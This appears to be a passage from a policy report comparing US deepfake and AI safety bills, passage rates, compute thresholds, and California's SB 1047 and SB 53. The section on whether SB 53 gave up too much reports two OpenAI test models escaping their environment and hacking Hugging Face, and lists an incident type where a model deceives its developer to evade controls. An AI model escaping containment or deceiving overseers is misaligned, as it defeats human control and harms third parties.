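| DEFIANCE Act (2026 version) | Fake sexual image made, shared or solicited without consent | None | Knew or recklessly ignored the lack of consent | Makers, sharers, people who request one | Person depicted | Stalled so far |
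| Texas SB 751 (2019) | Deceptive video within 30 days of a vote | None | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or sway the result | Makers who publish | Prosecutors | In force, little used |
| California AB 730 (2019) | Deceptive media within 60 days of a vote | None | Actual malice, and intent to injure or deceive | Posters, sharers | Candidate depicted | In force, little used |
| California AB 2655 (2024) | Reported election deepfake left online | Likely harm to a candidate or to trust in the result | A user's report | Large platforms | State officials, candidates | Blocked |
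| California AB 2839 (2024) | Realistic fake about an election | Likely harm to a candidate or to trust in the result | Knew it was false or recklessly disregarded that | Posters, sharers | Almost anyone who received it | Blocked |
| California AB 3211 (2024) | AI output without a hidden mark | None | None | AI companies, platforms, camera makers | The state | Stalled |
| California SB 942 (2024) | AI output without a hidden mark | None | None | Large AI companies | State and local government lawyers | In force, since expanded |
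| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | Tool that makes realistic nudes of real people | None | None | Tool owners | Person depicted, attorney general | Blocked for now, at least against xAI |

### Reading down the columns

A bill's trigger comes closest to predicting what happened to it. Bills about sexual images mostly passed, and no court has struck down any of those in the table. Bills about deceiving voters passed easily in the states but then did badly in court. The DEFIANCE Act fits this pattern less well, because it covers much the same images as the TAKE IT DOWN Act but has been pending in the House since January.

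Requiring proof of harm made no visible difference to whether a bill passed, since most of the enacted laws do not require it. The requirement mattered more to Judge Mendez, who objected that AB 2839 covered content that was only likely to do harm.

The mental-state column suggests that careful drafting did not help bills pass. S. 3805 required prosecutors to prove more about the defendant's mental state than most of the others did, while SB 942, the removal duty and HF 1606 have no mental-state requirement. One likely reason is that legislators hear from victims and companies, but seldom from the careless people an intent requirement would protect. In court, a strict mental-state requirement helped the laws on real intimate images but did not save AB 2839.

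Bills that regulated several industries at once tended to stall, though breadth seems to delay a bill more than defeat it. Clarke's last version, AB 3211 and NO FAKES all covered several industries, whereas SB 942, HF 1606 and the removal duty each regulated one kind of company. But Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers both publishers and toolmakers, and it passed unanimously. California also gave platforms and camera makers duties like those in AB 3211 only a year after that bill failed.

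I can find no link between who may enforce a bill and whether it passes. 

AB 2839's broad right to sue did count heavily against it in court, though, and no court has issued a comparable ruling on AB 730, which lets only the candidate sue.

### How often bills pass at all

Congress enacts very few of the bills its members introduce. In the next table, the 2017–2022 figures come from Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024), and the 2023–2024 figures come from LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. LegiScan seems to count resolutions as well as bills, which would make the share enacted look slightly smaller. The deepfake rows count entries in two Public Citizen trackers. The total for state AI bills comes from MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*.

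| Bills | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2017–2018 | 11,416 | 443 | 3.9% |
| Congress, 2019–2020 | 14,342 | 344 | 2.4% |
| Congress, 2021–2022 | 15,234 | 365 | 2.4% |
| Congress, 2023–2024 | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
| State bills on intimate deepfakes, to October 2025 | 272 | 96 | 35% |
| State bills on election deepfakes, to June 2026 | 189 | 42 | 22% |
| All state AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |

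If every federal bill had a 2.4% chance of becoming law, there would be a 78% chance that ten bills picked at random would all fail. If bad drafting halved each bill's chances, that figure would rise only to 89%. The failure of ten deepfake bills is therefore weak evidence that their drafting mattered.

These shares slightly understate what Congress does, because leaders often fold small bills into large ones. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, report that none of the 59 bills from Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, became law under its own name in 2023–2024, but other laws included much of the text of 11 of them. The defence act for 2024 also included most of a Senate bill on content provenance.

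*How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) reports that state legislatures pass, on average, over 30% of bills across all subjects. Bills on intimate deepfakes passed at about that rate, and election deepfake bills did worse. Deepfake bills look exceptionally successful only when compared with other AI bills. The comparison with the all-subject average is rough, because that average includes many routine bills, while Public Citizen's trackers include pending bills and several versions of the same proposal.

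Enactment rates also vary by tracker. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a database in which states enacted 21% of AI bills in 2025, nearly twice MultiState's share, so it is safer to compare rates within one tracker than across two.

Public Citizen's list of intimate deepfake bills allows two small tests of whether narrow bills do better. The list marks four bills as broad, three of them because they covered all nonconsensual deepfakes, and all four failed. This is consistent with narrow bills doing better, but if each of the four had an ordinary 35% chance of passing, all of them would still fail about 18% of the time. In the second test, the narrower bills did worse. About three in ten of the bills limited to minors passed, compared with nearly four in ten of those protecting everyone. Some of the failed bills on minors may have duplicated others that passed.

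### Explanations other than drafting

Bill sponsors in the majority party have an advantage, especially in the House. Volden and Wiseman score members of Congress on how many bills they sponsor, how far those bills get and how substantial they are, with an average score of 1. In the 2023–2024 House, majority members averaged 1.44 and minority members 0.55. The Senate gap was much smaller, at 1.11 to 0.88. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, most of the House advantage arises in committee, where Clarke's bills died.

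Clarke was in the majority for her first two attempts, Sasse's party controlled the Senate in 2018, and Klobuchar's did in 2024. Being in the minority may help explain why Clarke's third version and the DEFIANCE Act stalled in the House, but it cannot explain the early failures.

Support from both parties looks more important. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation* (2025) counts the deepfake bills before state legislatures in 2025 and those enacted by 10 July:

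- sponsors from both parties: 30 of 106, or 28%
- Republican sponsors only: 14 of 88, or 16%
- Democratic sponsors only: 15 of 141, or 11%.

The July cut-off undercounts Democratic bills that became law, since California's governor signs most bills in the autumn. It is also unclear whether having sponsors from both parties wins a bill votes, or whether bills that are easy to pass attract sponsors from both parties.

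Some bills had little time to pass. Sasse's bill had 13 days, New York's Senate had three days to consider A.8155-B, and AB 3211 had about a week after its last amendments. NO FAKES, the DEFIANCE Act, the Klobuchar bills and Clarke's third version all expired when the 2023–2024 Congress ended. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reports that this Congress enacted the fewest bills since at least the 1980s, and points to fights over spending deadlines and the House speakership.

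Studios and broadcasters organised against New York's 2018 bill, and the 2020 law addressed many of their objections. This is the best evidence that drafting mattered, but the effects of drafting and lobbying are hard to separate because the lobbyists' complaints were about the text. Winning over opponents has not been enough to pass other bills. Disney and the studios' association now support NO FAKES, and OpenAI and Microsoft supported AB 3211 shortly before it died.

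Public attention probably did more than better drafting to get bills passed. Ballotpedia counts 174 state deepfake laws from 2019 to July 2025, and 82% of them date from 2024 or 2025. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a flurry of bills after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift and of students at Westfield High School in New Jersey. The R Street Institute found little evidence that AI had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had expected, yet 25 states considered new bills on election deepfakes the next year.

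Attention does not guarantee passage. The Swift images prompted the DEFIANCE Act, which has still not become law.

### The same idea with a different result

The most useful comparisons are between bills that had similar wording or went through similar legislatures. The TAKE IT DOWN Act died in January 2025 because the House ran out of time, then became law that May. The Klobuchar bills stalled in the Senate while states passed similar wording by huge margins. In both cases, procedure and timing explain the different outcomes better than the wording does.

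Modest bills also failed. The Deepfake Report Act would have required only reports, and the federal bill on labelling political advertisements would not have taken any off the air. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, based on a tracker of state AI bills, found that none of about 24 state bills on studies or education had passed. That figure may be unreliable, because CAID sorted bills by words in their titles and wrongly lists the DEFIANCE Act as signed.

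By contrast, New York's replica bill and California's watermark bill each passed after its sponsors narrowed it or gave companies more time. But circumstances had also changed. Democrats had taken over New York's Senate, and California's AB 853 could build on SB 942, which was already law.

The experts who told Axios in 2019 that the early bills were too broad, too vague or too weak were largely right. There is much less reason to think those flaws stopped Congress from passing the bills. In the states, where more bills get a serious hearing, drafting probably did affect how long some of them took to pass.

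### Passing, surviving and being used

A provision that helps a bill pass can hurt it later, as AB 2839's special treatment of broadcasters and candidates did. Intent requirements help a law in court because they protect people who make honest mistakes, but they also give guilty people a defence, as Virginia's law does for Mei's colleague. The TAKE IT DOWN Act reduces this problem by requiring either intent to harm or actual harm.

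Duties on companies are the easiest to enforce, but when states impose them, they are also the hardest to defend in court, as California found when it lost AB 2655 under Section 230. Section 230 does not stop Congress from imposing such duties, which is one reason a removal duty could survive in federal law when California's did not. Letting many people sue also keeps enforcement costs low, but it exposes a law to the objection that defeated much of California's defence of AB 2839.

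Consent is one of the few tests that help a law at every stage, but election bills cannot easily use it. Legislators understand consent, courts have relied on it in upholding laws on real intimate images, and victims can testify about it. Sponsors of intimate deepfake bills could also build on existing laws, because 48 states had laws on intimate image abuse by 2023, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026).

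The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed without most of these safeguards. It probably passed because of its subject, the public uproar that Haynes Boone describes, and its pairing with a popular provision that created a new crime. No court has yet ruled on whether the missing safeguards matter.

Legislators do not seem to worry much about whether courts will uphold their bills. Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont enacted election deepfake laws between March and June 2026, according to Public Citizen, after judges had struck down similar laws in California and Hawaii. The Senate committee that handled Vermont's bill, S.23, had the judgment on California's AB 2839 among its papers.

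Most of the states that have passed election deepfake laws can still enforce them. Many of those laws have never faced a challenge, however, so their survival is weak evidence that they are constitutional. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Almost Every First-Generation State AI Law Has Failed. Here’s the Autopsy* (2026), which the challengers' lawyers have promoted, correctly describes the California rulings as a rout for the state, but its title is wrong about deepfake laws in general.

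### Larger studies and the limits of eight cases

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of passage. It examines 386 state AI bills, tracked to October 2025, for combinations of six state characteristics associated with success or failure: income, poverty, workforce skills, business conditions, the governor's party and how the state votes. Bills on responsible governance did best, with 44 of 114 (39%) passing. Only 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust passed, though 80% were still active.

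Bills failed more often in richer and better-educated states. Denford and colleagues suggest that such states attempt more ambitious bills, which divide the people affected. That would support the view that broad bills are more likely to fail, but the six characteristics describe states, not the wording of bills, so the explanation is a guess.

Eidelman and colleagues trained models on the text of more than a million state bills, together with facts about the legislature and the sponsors, to predict which bills would reach the floor. The models were on average 18% more accurate than simple state-by-state baselines, and text and context each improved the predictions. Much of the improvement from text may reflect a bill's subject. For example, a model can use the pattern that bills naming bridges pass, but that pattern is not evidence about good drafting.

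Research on deepfake bills is mostly descriptive. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, analysed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and found a fragmented approach, concentrated on political and sexual content. Fichtner and Strader (2026), in *Criminalizing Deepfakes*, reviewed 89 enacted laws in 41 states. Their review did not include failed bills, so it cannot explain why some bills passed, but it found that definitions varied widely, so legislatures evidently did not need one correct definition to pass a law.

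In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue that early AI bills won support from both parties because neither party was yet identified with the issue. Sponsors could therefore place a bill in whichever policy area was most likely to win it support. For example, they could present a bill on fake nudes as a sexual abuse bill instead of a technology bill. The study drew on a survey of 129 state legislators and four debates over AI regulation that led to laws between 2019 and 2022. The survey's response rate was about 2%, and the debates again included no failed bills.

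The eight cases here have a similar weakness. They are well known because they came first, passed or ended up in court, and thousands of obscure bills might show a different pattern. The cases are also not independent. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, used computational methods to analyse 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, and noted that such bills often borrow language from one another (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). Massachusetts copied Sasse's definition, and NO FAKES follows Tennessee's ELVIS Act, so two failures or two successes may be closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

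Some outcomes could also change, because NO FAKES and the DEFIANCE Act can still pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. If both pass, two of the six stalled entries in the comparison table would become enacted.

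## Definitions and liability in wider AI laws

The wording of deepfake bills had little visible effect on which ones passed, but it mattered a good deal in court. Drafters of other AI bills also have to define what the law covers and decide who is liable, and two California bills allow an unusually close comparison. The legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Wiener wrote a second bill on the same subject, SB 53, and Newsom signed it.

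### Technique, effect or size

A definition based on technique is easy to apply but goes out of date. A law that covered only the paired neural networks used in 2018 would miss most of today's image generators, which work differently.

Colorado's AI Act, which became law in May 2024, defined the systems it covered by their effect. It applied to AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a flat. If a landlord uses software to reject an applicant, it doesn't matter whether the software is a large language model or a simpler program. Such a definition stays useful as technology changes, but a software company may not know whether the law applies to its product, because that depends on how customers use it.

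A third option is to set a numerical threshold. California's watermark law at first used the number of monthly users, while SB 53 uses the amount of computation that goes into training a model. A company can work out that amount before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

### The line at 10^26 operations

Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

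training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so SB 53 covers the model. Training it on half as many tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the law's threshold.

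SB 53 also counts later training. If the company then spends 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards good results, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the law now applies. The text is less clear about a small model trained on a large model's answers. It counts the small model's own training but doesn't mention the computing used to train the large one.

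On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that cast doubt on this threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with California's count. One reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

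SB 53 covers Anthropic if even one of its models is above the compute threshold, because training one such model makes a company a "frontier developer". But the duties to publish reports and disclose incidents apply only to frontier models, so a company could release a very capable model below the threshold without publishing anything about it under SB 53.

Outsiders can judge whether a video looks real by watching it, but they have had to guess how much computing AI models took, because only the developers know. Brookings wrote that no current model reached 10^26 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, associated the leading models with about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said this four days before Anthropic published its figures.

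### Raising or lowering the line

Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold for training compute covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

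Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a company build an equally capable model with less computing. If new methods cut the computing needed by 90%, the model in the first example would need only 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Raising the threshold would then exclude even more of the models that regulators worry about.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the computing threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, according to comments by its co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. His worry is reasonable if the law relies on a computing threshold alone,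 but much less so if it also exempts companies with low revenue.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using training compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would face notification rules and closer testing, and the test results would help decide what precautions they needed. This seems the best use of a compute threshold, though it would miss dangerous models trained with less compute.

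An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust its scope, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt them. The department must consider whether outsiders can check who is covered, which is sensible because public estimates have differed widely.

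Money thresholds also cause problems, because a change in prices can decide whether a law covers the same model. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, as a California State Assembly analysis explains. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the model in the first example costs about $167 million to train. If the rent halves, training costs about $83 million and the bill no longer covers the model.

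SB 53 instead reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up with $2 billion from investors, few customers and a model far above the compute threshold would avoid those duties. It would still have to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

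| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some modified versions | Over 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, do not mislead the public |
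| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed with the required report |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
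| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computing, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The biggest change was to liability. Under *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), a court could have decided that a company's precautions were inadequate. Under SB 53, the company writes its own safety plan, and the state can penalise it for breaking the plan or failing to publish one. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes SB 53 as a step back from direct mandates on how companies operate.

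SB 53 also has smaller penalties than SB 1047 proposed. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, though mostly where the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that can be fined that amount.

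In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, arguing that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations, so the threshold can't explain why he accepted the second bill. SB 53's lighter duties and penalties are a better explanation.

This is stronger evidence that drafting matters than most of the deepfake cases provide, because the two bills had the same author, governor and subject and came only a year apart. But it is still only one governor's decision, and Newsom may have found the second bill easier to sign because it followed his own experts' advice. He had convened an expert group in the meantime, and Wiener built the bill on its recommendations, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 1047 had passed both chambers with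 its stricter liability intact, so the wording mattered more to the governor than to legislators.

### Whether SB 53 gave up too much

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hack triggered no duty under SB 53 and that the public learned of it only because OpenAI disclosed it.

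McCandlish says the law did not apply because of its computing threshold. State officials instead said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The text gives the state's account more support. SB 53 requires a report in four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this causes death or injury.
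- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Only the last of these easily covers a hack that injures nobody, and the state could argue that this hack didn't come close enough to catastrophe. If that were right, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made the incident reportable unless the definition of harm also changed.

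OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. This would let the state learn of a serious break-in before anyone was hurt.

Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would have had a better chance of covering the hack, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. But the models would still have had to meet the bill's thresholds for both computing and cost.

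Critics had complained about SB 53 well before the hack. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) argues that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), argues that late amendments left fewer employees able to speak out safely. The new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

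Penalising companies for breaking their own plans gives them a reason to keep those plans vague, because detailed promises give the attorney general more to enforce. SB 53 lists the topics a plan must address but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A company can also weaken its plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one of whom has since joined Anthropic, defend SB 53's approach. They argue that AI changes too fast for legislators to know which precautions work, and that waiting for certainty is also dangerous. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. They don't treat the law as sufficient, however, and want California to get better information about serious incidents.

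That is a good case for SB 53 as a first step, and Newsom has begun to take another. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The hacks probably did more than the narrow law to change his mind.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

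Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The amended act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments also changed the size test. The original version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for their most advanced models, while the amended one uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. The spending test would have covered well-funded start-ups that SB 53 mostly misses. Revenue is easier to check from a company's accounts, and sharing California's threshold gives companies operating in both states one rule to follow.

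Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 has inspired New York and Illinois. New York's outcome is therefore not fully independent evidence that legislatures prefer transparency to liability.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 act set a broad duty instead of a size threshold. It required companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on traits such as race or disability. A company that completed certain steps, such as assessing the system's impact, could be presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

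A duty of care is flexible because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology, but it leaves a company unsure what to do until a court has ruled on a similar case. A landlord who buys software to rank rental applicants may not know how to test it for bias, and the software's maker may not know how the landlord uses the rankings.

Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions and explaining unfavourable ones. It drops the act's general duty of care, which nobody ever had to comply with.

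Legislators in both New York and Colorado passed a broad liability rule, then replaced it with something closer to a disclosure rule. This fits the pattern of California's SB 1047, though industry also put heavy pressure on all three states, and the federal government put pressure on Colorado.

### Free-speech challenges to disclosure rules

Disclosure requirements are easier to enact, but they compel companies to speak, so they can raise First Amendment problems that a safety duty might avoid. The most direct challenge is xAI's December 2025 lawsuit against a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. xAI argued that the law compels speech and reveals trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

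xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026. It argued that the original AI Act would force it to change what its chatbot says about contested subjects, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. The legislature's decision to replace the act made a ruling on the duty of care less likely, but Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* was still treating Colorado as the test case in October.

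No company appears to have challenged SB 53 on these grounds, possibly because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The closest precedent is a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling against part of a California social media law. The law made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this probably compelled companies to give opinions on controversial questions, and it applied strict scrutiny.

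A developer could make the same argument about "catastrophic risk", since people disagree about whether AI poses one. California would answer that a company's safety tests are facts about its own product, which makes disclosing them closer to the advertising disclosures in *Zauderer*. That answer works well for a release date or a test result, but less well for a company's prediction about whether its model could help someone build a weapon. SB 53 also requires companies to send some reports to the state confidentially, so they don't have to make those statements publicly but still have to write them.

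### Federal attempts to displace state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump sought to limit those laws by executive order, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over them and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. In the order, he also criticised Colorado's act by name and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money.

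An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported California in the election deepfake case, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal attempt to do so since the order. EPIC is right about the president. Agencies can sometimes override state law, but only with power from Congress, which has given none of them general authority over AI.

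The most detailed proposal in Congress came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

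The draft's effect would depend on the meaning of "development", a word that GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also uses to describe the draft's scope. The term clearly covers SB 53 and excludes a law against posting a fake nude of a colleague. California's watermark rules and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools are harder to classify, because they regulate a product the public uses by restricting how companies build it. Companies and states could spend most of the three years arguing over whether such laws are pre-empted.

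By early December, Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is asking for federal rules that would set minimum requirements and let states go further. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after Democrats take control but thinks a federal standard is possible.

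California's SB 53 includes provisions that prepare for a possible federal AI law. It lets the state accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and it requires the Department of Technology to take federal definitions into account. These provisions are more useful than the clause saying that SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, because that would be true without the clause.

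### Speech and conduct

Synthetic-media laws regulate expression, while much of SB 1047 and SB 53 regulates conduct. A rule that a company must protect its model from theft applies regardless of the model's output, so a court has little reason to apply strict scrutiny. California's election deepfake law failed because of defects such as punishing attacks on candidates but not flattery, which have no close equivalent in a rule about computer security. SB 1047 failed because the governor vetoed it, and Congress is a more immediate threat to SB 53 than a free-speech challenge.

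A law against fake nudes can make liability depend on whether the person depicted consented. AI safety laws can't use that test, because nobody can give or refuse consent on behalf of everyone a cyberattack might hurt. Their drafters have to define unacceptable risk instead, which is much harder than determining whether one person agreed. They also have fewer victims to call as witnesses, since the catastrophes covered by California's SB 53 have not happened.

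Like the watermark rules, a safety law is relatively easy to enforce because it applies to companies, but the few rich developers it covers can afford lobbyists.

The line between speech and conduct is not always clear. Publishing a safety framework is speech, and xAI, in its suit against Colorado, treats a chatbot's answers as speech too. Minnesota argues nearly the opposite in defending its nudification ban, which it says regulates a product. If courts accept Minnesota's argument about image-generating software, states will find it easier to defend safety rules for software that produces text or code. If they agree with xAI, state rules on what a model must refuse to do may have to meet the same tests as a ban on a video.
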